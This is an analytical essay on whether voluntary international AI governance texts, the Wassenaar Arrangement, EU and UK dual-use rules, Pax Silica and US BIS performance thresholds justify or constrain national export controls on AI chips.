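Western governments also defended export controls in general. They said that common lists and guidelines build trust and so make trade easier, and some said there was no evidence that controls measurably affect economic development. They cited studies finding that countries that adopt export controls also trade more in high technology. This evidence is limited. Countries with advanced industries have more reason to adopt controls, so high-technology trade may lead to controls rather than result from them. The studies also cover countries that impose controls, whereas the complaint comes from countries subject to them.

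Growing support for the resolutions does not show that 105 governments oppose chip controls. SIPRI found that the resolutions drew on wider grievances, including over Western sanctions and rich countries' failure to share nuclear and biological technology, and that sanctions often limit access more than export controls do. A government that voted yes because its hospitals cannot import equipment may have no view on chip controls. Several supporters also belong to export-control groups. Brazil switched from abstaining to voting yes in 2024, when it had just chaired two of them.

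A government's written submission is a good place to start looking for its reasons. The 2021 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the United Nations published the replies, including one from the European Union, in a 78-page report in 2022.

### How China describes the resolutions

China's summaries of the resolution vary. In a speech that its Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in October 2025, China's delegate said the resolution urges the countries concerned to lift undue export controls. The operative text of 2021 and 2024 is narrower and concerns only restrictions that conflict with a state's obligations.

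A ministry spokeswoman was more careful in November 2026. According to Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), she said the new resolution urged states to avoid restrictive measures inconsistent with their international obligations. When the Assembly adopted it a month later, her colleague linked it to AI, which he said was widening the gap between rich and poor countries. He added that abusing export controls and building a technological "iron curtain" were unpopular. His remarks express China's opinion about the vote, not the text of the resolution.

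### The Russian draft of November 2026

Russia tried a different approach in November 2026, with a draft resolution on AI governance in the Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). According to a Russian diplomat, its drafters stressed that AI should not be a monopoly of chosen states or companies, and called for wider access to technology for developing countries (Алешин, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*, 2026).

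Most of the recorded objections were not about chip controls, even though this language sounds like an argument against them. The United States said the draft favoured certain technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said it prejudged a separate UN process on digital policy, and Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Their votes against the draft are therefore poor evidence that these governments oppose wider access. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next UN dialogue on AI.

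The vote shows how quickly the consensus of 2024 has weakened. That year, governments adopted two AI resolutions without a vote. Two years later, a text that also promised wider access drew more votes against and more abstentions than the peaceful-uses texts did in the 2021 Assembly vote or the 2024 committee vote.

### The military declarations

The declarations on military AI are about how armed forces behave once they have the technology. They don't set rules on access to chips, even though military use is the main reason governments give for controlling chips.

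The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states agreed to legal reviews of military AI, oversight by senior officials, realistic testing, and training for the people who use it. The declaration is not legally binding and does not address who may buy chips. The Pax Silica declaration on AI supply chains, also led by the United States, is much closer to that subject.

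The endorsing states said that armed forces should be able to disengage or deactivate military AI systems that behave in unintended ways. This concerns a state's control over weapons and software it has deployed itself, so it does not support a manufacturer or foreign government remotely disabling someone else's chips.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced three texts, with falling support from the largest powers:

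- At The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action.
- At Seoul in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action. The United States was among them and China was not.
- At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending signed a set of principles. Both the United States and China declined.

The Blueprint contains the passage most useful to a government restricting chips. The states that endorsed the Blueprint said it was necessary to prevent AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A government could reasonably cite this passage when refusing chips to a laboratory known to work on nuclear weapons. It would need much more evidence to cite the passage in support of a control on a whole country's commercial data centres. Nor could it claim China's agreement, since China did not endorse the Blueprint.

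The American refusal in 2026 was part of a wider change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted in 2025 against an Assembly resolution on military AI, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi, after supporting a similar one the year before. American diplomats said the resolution risked leading towards global governance of the technology. A government that objects to global rules on military AI is unlikely to want global rules on the chips it runs on, even if it controls those chips itself.

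### The frontier AI call and China's new organisation

Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September 2026. Frontier models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. Neither the United States nor China was among the governments behind the call, although their companies develop most of these models.

The word "control" in the title does not make the call a basis for export controls on chips, because a government can control frontier models by testing them before release, licensing their developers or making companies report accidents. It could also limit the computing power that developers use, but anyone citing the call in support of such limits would need to point to the words that recommend them. The call also lacks the support of the United States, the country whose export rules matter most.

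*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) traces China's own national proposals from 2023 to 2025. The first, the Global AI Governance Initiative, addresses hardware most directly. In it, China opposed disrupting the global AI supply chain through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures. In a later action plan, China called for building more computing infrastructure and helping developing countries use AI. These documents are good evidence of Chinese policy, but no other government accepted an obligation through them.

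In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it had proposed a year earlier. Calling a body an organisation does not make its commitments more binding than those in a declaration. The World Health Organization was founded by a treaty that its members ratified, whereas the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe grew out of political commitments and still has no founding treaty in force. The Chinese-led body's founding document is probably a treaty if it has clauses on ratification and entry into force and places legal duties on members.

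Even a binding founding document would oblige only the states that joined. It could affect chip controls only if it included a specific rule on technology exports, since a general promise to cooperate on AI leaves members free to decide what they sell. If China and its partners wrote such a rule, it would limit China's restrictions on fellow members but not American ones.

### One resolution, two arguments

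Because the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's AI resolution in 2024, both can claim the pair as their own.

American officials have cited resolution 78/265 mainly as proof of leadership on safety. In October 2024 the White House mentioned the resolution and China's co-sponsorship of it in a fact sheet about a national security memorandum on AI. The memorandum treated the supply of advanced chips as a security matter. On this view, guarding a technological lead supports responsible governance, because a country that leads can set the standards for safe AI.

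China emphasises access. When its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, discussed resolution 78/311 with reporters in July 2024, he also criticised American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI. The link is that if AI should help every country develop and the business environment should not discriminate, a country that cuts another off from money or hardware is acting against the resolution's purpose.

Both governments quote the texts accurately but selectively. The United States omits the promise to narrow digital divides, and China omits the limit of both resolutions to civilian AI. China's argument is more relevant to chips because the passages it relies on are at least about access to technology, while the safety passages have very little to do with who may buy a processor. But the United States loses little if its textual argument is weaker, because it does not need a UN resolution to justify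 its controls in law.

### Does silence on chips leave states free?

A state may control its exports unless a binding rule limits it, so exporting governments are often free to impose chip controls. They might argue that they have this freedom because none of these texts forbids such controls, but the texts are voluntary, and their silence doesn't change what a state may legally do.

As with the failed proposals for new cyber norms, silence is weak evidence of what governments think. States left military matters out of the two AI resolutions of 2024, so one would not expect those texts to contain a view on security exports. The Political Declaration was about the conduct of armed forces.

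### Do calls for access make a restriction a breach?

Governments' repeated calls for access to technology do not legally prevent a state from restricting chips, because UN General Assembly resolutions are normally recommendations and the declarations are not binding. It is sometimes fair to say that a state restricting chips goes back on a political commitment, depending on whether it accepted the call for access and what that call asked for.

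The peaceful-uses resolutions come closest to addressing export restrictions directly, but the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea voted against the 2024 draft. Other countries can criticise them for ignoring a majority, but not for breaking a promise. Governments that voted yes, including China's, face a stronger expectation to follow the resolution. In 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, metals used in some semiconductors. Since it voted against undue restrictions on peaceful technology, it should be ready to explain why its own are justified.

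The United States let the Global Digital Compact pass, so other governments can fairly cite the compact's political commitment against it. But that commitment is to widen access to computing power in general, so one refused licence does not show that a government has abandoned it. Other governments could fairly call it a departure from the compact if a country denied a developing country's universities both chips and rented computing power, gave no security reason, and offered nothing in their place.

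A refusal to sell chips to a military contractor is the opposite case. The compact does not concern military computing, and the peaceful-uses resolutions do not protect purchases for non-peaceful purposes. Most real controls fall between these cases because they cover many civilian buyers to stop a few military ones. Critics of such a control can reasonably cite the calls for access and demand that the exporter explain why a narrower rule could not stop the military buyers.

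## How voluntary export-control arrangements become national chip rules

A voluntary commitment leads most clearly to binding chip restrictions when governments agree on a list of goods and each writes that list into its own export law. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do this for weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). Since 2022 Russia, a member, has blocked several additions to the list, so governments that wanted to control advanced chips and chipmaking machines have adopted similar rules without the Arrangement's agreement.

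### From a proposal to a licence requirement

Thirty-three countries founded the Wassenaar Arrangement in July 1996, according to its overview. The Arrangement replaced CoCom, a Cold War body through which Western allies restricted exports to communist states. A CoCom member could veto another member's export, which no Wassenaar member can do. The 42 members now include the United States, Russia, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and India, but not China, Israel or Singapore.

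A new control passes through six steps:

1. A member proposes an entry for the list. Under the members' selection criteria, the item should be important to military capabilities. They also consider whether countries outside the Arrangement sell it, whether export controls on it would be effective, and whether they can describe it clearly and objectively.
2. Government specialists in the Experts Group, which the Netherlands currently chairs, negotiate the wording and the technical thresholds. For a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns, a threshold might be the smallest feature it can print.
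3. The plenary, which normally meets in December, accepts or rejects the result. Every decision needs consensus, so one member can block an entry.
4. If all agree, the Arrangement publishes the amended list.
5. Each member changes its own law. The United States amends its Commerce Control List, the EU replaces an annex to its dual-use regulation, and British ministers put amending regulations before Parliament.
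6. Licensing officials decide on individual exports. Listing an item means that an exporter needs permission, not that the government will refuse it.

Governments treat the Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text, the *Initial Elements* (1996), as a political commitment, and no parliament ratified it as a treaty. Its promise that members "will control all items" on the lists is worded like a legal duty, but the text also makes each state solely responsible for deciding what to export and leaves all measures to "national discretion".

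The members put some pressure on one another through disclosure. If one state refuses a licence, the others may still approve the same sale. But a state that approves an essentially identical transaction within three years of the refusal should tell all the other members, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60.

Software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors, a structure used in the most advanced processors, went through these steps. The members agreed to control it in December 2021, before the war in Ukraine. The United States put the control into force in August 2022 and the EU in January 2023, so for about five months the software was on the American list but not the EU's.

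The list had also made an earlier chip restriction possible. ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines were already on it when the Dutch government did not renew the company's licence for China in 2019, so the Netherlands needed no new rule to stop the shipment. The Arrangement would also have allowed it to grant the licence.

### The promises about targeting and civil trade

In the *Initial Elements*, the members also promised that the Arrangement would "not be directed against any state or group of states" and would "not impede bona fide civil transactions". Both promises matter for chips because the main American controls single out China and affect many civilian buyers.

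A critic can argue that a government departs from the first promise when it writes a rule around one country, and from the second when it presumes that it will refuse a licence for an ordinary commercial data centre. *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), an essay on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, raises a related objection, that the United States has sorted countries into tiers of access to chips without their consent and with no forum where they can contest the result. It prefers the Wassenaar model, with its published lists and regular reviews. The objection to tiers has lost some force since the essay appeared in June, because the United States formally rescinded the tiered rule in November 2026 and said it had never enforced it.

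Defenders of export controls also quote the Arrangement's promise not to impede civil transactions. A chapter hosted by the WTO uses it to support the claim that national controls under the Arrangement are consistent with states' other commitments. The promise proves little about any particular chip control, because a government may not have kept it.

Defenders have a better argument from the preceding paragraph of the *Initial Elements*, where the members said they would cooperate to keep sensitive goods from military end-uses if a state's behaviour became "a cause for serious concern". They evidently expected to treat some countries differently from others. On this view, a sale to a Chinese company that shares its computing power with the armed forces is not a bona fide civil transaction, even if the contract specifies civilian use.

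As with norm 13(i), that argument is much stronger when applied to a buyer with known military links than to a whole country. The members also did not define "bona fide". A licensing system that approves genuine civilian sales fits the promise well, but a general presumption of refusal does not.

The promises, however, are about what the *Arrangement* will do, and the American controls on AI chips for China are national measures that its members never jointly adopted. Imposing them therefore does not by itself show that the United States broke the Arrangement's rules. But a government that defends its own chip control as an application of Wassenaar principles should be ready to explain how the control fits both promises.

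### The 2013 control on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members expanded the list to include tools for breaking into computers. European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents, and the United Kingdom proposed a control. These tools are much closer than processors to the "malicious ICT tools" in norm 13(i), and the G7's reading of the norm most naturally covers export controls of this kind.

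The members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection by security tools or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or modify data, or change the normal path of a program so that it would run someone else's instructions.

They listed the systems, equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The aim was to control the console that a spyware company sells to a police force, but not the malicious code that ends up on a victim's phone. If that code had been controlled too, a victim might have needed a licence to send an infected file abroad for analysis.

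Security researchers objected that the definition described a technique, not a harmful purpose. Defenders also write programs that bypass protections and run their own instructions, to prove that a flaw is real. Researchers worried most about the control on technology. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product has to explain how to exploit it so that the company can fix it, and that explanation might count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. The list's exemption for information already in the public domain would not cover the explanation, because responsible researchers keep a flaw secret until the company has repaired it.

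National versions differed widely:

- The EU copied the entry into its list, with effect from 31 December 2014. Member states still decided on licences. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a broad licence for many countries in 2015 and withdrew it the following year, although the list entry had not changed in between.
- The United States proposed a stricter version in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for tools that used previously unknown flaws. The government received hundreds of comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, or even tens of thousands, and the government did not put the proposal into force.
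- Japan adopted the control, and uncertainty about the licences contributed to the American company HP's decision to withdraw from a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015. The contest paid researchers to demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers could fix them.

The United States asked the other members to change the text. Its first attempt, in 2016, largely failed. By the end of 2017 the members had narrowed the entry to tools for the generation, "command and control" or delivery of intrusion software. They also exempted technology exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks, and software that only provides authorised updates.

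The United States published its own rule in October 2021 and put it into force in March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to the control. The rule allowed most exports without a licence and focused its restrictions on certain governments and destinations. Other members could complain about the delay, but none had a legal right to make the United States act.

A chip's processing speed and memory bandwidth are measurable, so officials can describe a chip far more precisely than they can describe a program by its technique. But a performance threshold does not distinguish legitimate users, such as hospitals, from weapons laboratories.

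### Chip controls without consensus

Agreement within the Wassenaar Arrangement became harder after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, though members still made some changes. In the *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), the Japanese chair reported updated entries for lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of certain temperature sensors, but did not mention chips. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, Russia vetoed several other additions, which led a growing number of states, and the EU, to adopt those controls themselves.

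Russia's veto only partly explains the American rules. The October 2022 controls went beyond adding items to a common list and were aimed mainly at one country's ability to build supercomputers and make advanced chips. The United States would probably have struggled to get the other members to adopt such a policy even without Russia. The veto better explains the later European entries, which apply to goods that governments had discussed in the Arrangement.

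The United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports too, because their companies also make essential chipmaking machines. In January 2023 the three governments reportedly reached an understanding, but they published no text. The public can therefore see the rules each government later enacted but not what it had promised the others.

| Government | Date in force | Main items |
|---|---|---|
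| United States | October 2022, with major extensions in 2023 and 2024 | AI chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking equipment, and later high-bandwidth memory |
| Japan | 23 July 2023 | 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching |
| Netherlands | 1 September 2023 | Advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines and some deposition equipment |
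| United Kingdom | 1 April 2024 | Certain semiconductor, quantum and advanced materials technologies |
| Canada | 20 July 2024 | Quantum computers and technology for making some advanced chips |
| Netherlands | 7 September 2024 | Further, slightly older models of deep ultraviolet machine |
| Netherlands | 1 April 2025 | Some equipment for measuring and inspecting chips |
| European Union | 15 November 2025 | Quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips |
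| European Union | 20 November 2026 | More chips, EUV equipment and machines for cleaning single wafers |

These controls are similar but not identical. The Japanese and Dutch rules do not name China. Japan requires permission for exports to all destinations but makes it easier to obtain for 42 friendly ones, which do not include China. The Dutch trade minister gave parliament three aims in March 2023: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence, and to preserve the country's technological lead. Only the first aim clearly matches the purposes in the *Initial Elements*.

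The allies faced some pressure. The United States uses its foreign direct product rules to claim authority over some goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. In *Chips, China and Choke Points*, Steinfeld describes how it added two such rules in December 2024 to extend that authority over chipmaking equipment. It exempted a group of countries including Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. A government could therefore make more of the licensing decisions itself if it kept its controls in line with American ones.

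The United States also gave other countries an incentive to adopt equivalent controls. In September 2024 it began letting exporters send certain quantum and chipmaking items without a licence to countries that had done so. Members of a common list get a similar benefit, but here the United States decides which countries qualify.

Since September 2023, Dutch law has required ASML to obtain licences to export its most advanced deep ultraviolet machines. *Rationed Intelligence* therefore goes too far when it attributes foreign companies' compliance to the consequences of defying Washington and not to any legal obligation. American pressure may help explain why the Netherlands adopted the rule, but ASML is still legally required to follow it.

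Supporters of the controls want countries to align them more closely. Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep China from equipment critical to its military ambitions. The practical case for alignment is strong for machines that only a few allied countries make, since a single supplier willing to sell to China could defeat the controls. The complaint of civilian buyers remains unresolved, because they have fewer alternatives when the suppliers act together.

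### How the EU turned blocked proposals into law

WorldECR (2024), a trade publication, reported that the United States and its allies were examining a more formal option, a "Wassenaar minus one" coalition without Russia, and that discussions had begun at a US–EU meeting that January. Expelling Russia would be difficult because the *Initial Elements* contain no procedure for it and all decisions need consensus.

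Export licensing in the EU is mostly a matter for member states, and several had begun to adopt national controls. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that EU law already lets one member state require licences for items on another's published list. This helps to close gaps, but an exporter could still face different rules in different member states.

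In May 2024 EU ministers agreed to work on putting controls into EU law that the EU's trade commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, described as "agreed at multilateral level but where formal adoption is blocked by Russia" (Export Compliance Daily, *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia*, 2024). "Agreed" overstates the controls' status, since agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement requires every member, including Russia.

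The European Commission eventually used its existing power under Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets it update the common list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the international export-control groups. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission relied on this statement in the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), and said that its power extended to commitments the Arrangement had not yet added to its own list.

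An exporter might challenge that reading. If the Arrangement rejected a control, it is odd to say that states accepted it as members of the Arrangement. Cyprus is not a member, so only 26 of the 27 EU states could have accepted a control in that capacity. The Commission can reply that the regulation refers to what member states accepted, not what the whole Arrangement adopted, and that Cyprus accepted the same controls. That reply is reasonable but open to dispute, and only the EU's courts could settle the point.

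The regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so a chip exporter in Germany or Spain must follow it even without a national law. An informal promise by 27 governments became law for every exporter in the EU in less than six months, from the notification in May to publication in November.

The EU's item codes help readers tell the two kinds of control apart. A zero after the letter, as in 3A001, normally indicates an entry from the Wassenaar list. The new entries have a five there instead, as in 3A501 for electronic components, and the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates Dual-Use Control List* calls them the "500" series. A government therefore can't cite 3A501 as proof that Wassenaar members agreed to the control.

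The EU used the same method again in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes new entries for some advanced computing chips, including ones with "one or more digital processing units". That description fits almost any processor, so whether a chip needs a licence depends on the technical parameters in the annex. The Council and the European Parliament had two months to examine the update before it took effect on 20 November, according to the software company AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) and The Brussels Times.

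British officials made the same distinction openly. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) lists changes agreed through Wassenaar and similar groups under one point, and chipmaking equipment and advanced computing under another, as part of the UK's "wider international commitments". Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November, and they were due to come into force on 1 December 2026, according to an updated notice reproduced by the sanctions blog Mr. Sanctions. Once in force, both kinds of control bind British exporters equally.

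### The Pall Mall Process

France and the United Kingdom launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with the market in commercial hacking tools. The process includes companies, researchers and civil society groups as well as governments. More than 20 governments supported its Code of Practice for States after a conference in Paris in April 2025.

The code is voluntary. Its supporters agreed to regulate the development, sale and use of these tools, and the measures they can take include export controls and licensing. They also recognised that legitimate security work needs some of the same tools, which governments had learned from the 2013 control. The code has no control list of its own, so a government that wants to control exports still has to use existing lists or write a national rule.

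Israel, where the spyware company NSO Group is based, did not support the code. It also does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, although it has written the Arrangement's dual-use list into its export law. An important supplier can therefore follow a voluntary list without joining the group that wrote it, and still approve sales that other governments would refuse.

The code is useful for chips mainly as a comparison. It supports licensing for products built or sold to break into computers, but it has no provisions on general-purpose processors. A government that cited it to support a ban on AI chips would face the same objection as one that called the chips malicious tools under norm 13(i).

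### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by an American technology think tank, lists seven signatories to the initiative's declaration at its launch in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026. By August, the declaration had 25 signatories.

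The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the Commission signed the declaration on the EU's behalf on 25 June and committed itself to working with partners on AI and supply-chain security. Thirty-five countries have signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, but it concerns wider access to AI and its infrastructure, so that number is not evidence of support for the supply-chain declaration.

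The signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration describe a reliable supply chain as indispensable to their mutual economic security and AI as a transformative force for long-term prosperity, according to New Kerala's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Declaration, Rejects "Weaponised Dependency"* (2026). The declaration expresses shared aims but has no list of controlled chips, and signing it does not commit a government to refuse a particular sale.

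The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some have called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the semiconductor supply chain, while the State Department has consistently presented it as being about AI more than semiconductors. Both descriptions could turn out to be right. The signatories control important parts of the supply chain, and regular meetings could make it easier for them to agree on controls. So far, though, the declaration shows that they have formed a coalition but not that they have agreed on a common export policy.

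The American rule of November 2026 shows how little the Pax Silica declaration limits its members. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to five countries where the United States sees a higher risk of diversion. One of them is Singapore, a founding signatory. The requirement has an exception for companies headquartered in the United States, but the rule's summary mentions none for companies from other signatory countries. Singapore could reasonably complain that this is a poor way to treat a trusted partner, but it could not claim a right to the chips under the declaration.

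### What a voluntary list adds

Governments use a voluntary list even though only national law is binding, partly because each wants some assurance that others will impose similar controls before it restricts its own companies. A Dutch manufacturer will accept a lost sale more readily if a Japanese rival cannot take the order. A common list also gives customs officers and exporters in many countries the same technical description, and the Arrangement's notifications let governments see when one country undercuts another.

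These benefits depend on agreement that already exists. The members could add chip-design software in 2021 because every government, including Russia's, accepted the control. Having a shared list did not restore that agreement when it broke down. The states that still agreed went ahead with new rules without Russia, which suggests that the main suppliers' support mattered more than the Arrangement's formal approval. The Arrangement still helped, because it had given these states years of technical discussion and a shared vocabulary for the new rules.

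It is harder to say whether a particular list entry *caused* a national control. The link is direct for the EU's 2023 control on chip-design software, because the EU updates its list to match the Arrangement's. The Netherlands, however, adopted its 2023 rule with no new Wassenaar entry and under considerable American pressure. Both facts are relevant when citing the Dutch rule as an example of voluntary commitments leading to national controls.

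Norm 13(i) lacks the features that make the Wassenaar route effective. It has no list of goods or technical thresholds, and no group of suppliers that meets each year to update one. A government could use the norm to explain why it supports a control on intrusion tools, and then propose that control to Wassenaar members in Vienna. For AI chips, the government would have to work out nearly everything itself, including how to define the controlled chips and why to refuse a buyer, and then persuade other suppliers to do the same.

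## How to judge a restriction on exporting AI chips

The chip controls with the widest effect are American, and they rest on a US statute, not a voluntary norm. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes them, and companies that break them face US penalties. Whether the controls are lawful under international law depends mainly on the GATT. The hardest question is whether the treaty's security exception covers a rule that restricts a whole country's computing power, which no WTO panel has decided.

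### American controls since 2022

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips, and for chipmaking equipment, going to China |
| October 2023 | A new performance formula, after Nvidia had redesigned its chips to fall outside the first limits |
| January 2025 | A worldwide system with three tiers of countries |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the tiers |
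| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some powerful chips for China |
| 31 May 2026 | Guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of restricted companies |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for some overseas data centres and for five more countries, and formal repeal of the tiers |

The Bureau of Industry and Security has said that the 2022 and 2023 rules are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

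Many of the controlled chips never enter the United States. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip meets that test, including those that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The November rule leaves the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule in place for advanced computing chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

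The tier system would have left the United States and 18 allies almost unrestricted and shut out 23 countries under American arms embargoes. Each remaining country would have had a quota, which the essay on Völkerrechtsblog puts at about 50,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 from 2025 to 2027. A government could have doubled its quota by agreeing to align its export controls with American standards.

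In January 2026 BIS relaxed its licensing policy for China. Until then it presumed it would refuse a licence for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It now considers each application individually, subject to testing by an independent laboratory, checks on the customer and a cap tied to the product's sales in the United States. A 25% tariff applies to chips made abroad that pass through the United States on the way to the buyer.

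The May guidance dealt with a different gap: companies that belong to a Chinese group but are located outside China. BIS holds that a chip for a company headquartered in China, or with a Chinese ultimate parent, needs a licence wherever the company takes delivery. Days later, a reporter asked China's commerce ministry about an American move to close chip-related "regulatory loopholes". Its spokesperson called on the United States to stop discriminatory measures against China, according to *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (闫, 2026).

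### How the performance threshold works

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the present formula in October 2023, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. It gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by length stops a manufacturer from lowering a chip's score simply by quoting its speed for longer numbers, which the chip processes more slowly.

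- **H100:** 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers × 8 = 15,832
- **H20:** 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers × 8 = 2,368

The main limit is a total processing performance of 4,800. The H100 has more than three times that, and the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has less than half.

A less powerful chip may still need a licence, depending on its performance density, which is its TPP score divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. One lower limit starts at a score of 2,400 and a density of 1.6, and another starts at a score of 1,600 and a density of 3.2. The H20 has about 814 square millimetres of silicon, so its density is roughly 2.9. It fell below the first limit by 32 TPP points and the second by about 0.3 of density. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 anyway, so a chip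 below the published limits may still need one.

The later rules use the same unit. Case-by-case review for China covers chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The November rule requires a licence when the chips that a data centre makes available to Chinese customers have a combined score above 12,000,000. An H100 scores 15,832, so 758 of them are enough to require a licence, far fewer than developers of the largest models use.

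A government cannot derive any of these numbers from a UN text. Norm 13(i) uses the words "reasonable", "malicious" and "harmful" but gives no unit for measuring them. A government could quote it equally well for a limit of 2,400, 4,800 or 21,000. The norm could at most support the general purpose of a control, so the exporting government has to justify the threshold with technical and military evidence.

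### The November 2026 rule

The rule, which BIS released for public inspection on 16 November under the number RIN 0694-AK50, has two main parts.

The first is about renting computing power. A company needs a licence to export chips, or to pass them on abroad, if it knows they are going to a data centre that will give companies headquartered in China more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes. Several data centres count as one if their operator has linked them to share work. The requirement can also arise later, when an operator that bought its chips for other customers starts renting them to a Chinese company. Operators that were already renting to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

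This is a considerable change. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS has not exactly reversed that advice, because the licence still applies to the chip and not to the rental.

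The second part is the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It applies whoever the final customer is, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule does not set out, for each country, the evidence that buyers there divert chips.

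The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its authority for acting without the usual advance notice and public comment. In the rule's summary and opening statement of purpose, BIS relies on American national security and foreign policy interests and mentions no international norm.

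The nearest thing to an international reference is in the 2018 Act, where Congress declared that export controls should be coordinated with the multilateral control arrangements, which include Wassenaar. That is a statement of American policy, and Russia's veto has made it hard to follow for chips. Congress also listed preserving American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing among the Act's purposes, and China has since used this against the controls.

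### The November rule and norm 13(i)

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not cite the supply-chain norm, but an American official might do so later. The dangers BIS names are better weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", theft of algorithms, and disinformation. The norm's second sentence is about malicious tools, so its concern extends to the cyber operations but not to the weapons, which are the main reason for the controls.

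For the cyber operations, the official would still have to treat chips as an input to somebody's malicious tools, and that argument suits a known attacker much better than it suits all large Chinese customers. The rule is somewhat narrower than a general ban, which makes it easier to call a reasonable step. Officials review each application for the data-centre licence on its merits, smaller customers fall below the threshold, and BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. But a data centre still needs a licence to rent more than 758 H100s to a Chinese hospital group or car manufacturer, even if there is no sign that the customer has ever attacked anyone.

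The part about the five countries fits the 2021 guidance less well. Under that guidance, a state's criteria for managing supply-chain risk should be transparent and objective. By that standard, a government that picks out Thailand and Brazil should be willing to publish its reasons. BIS could reply that the guidance covers risk from suppliers, not buyers, but then it could not rely on the guidance either.

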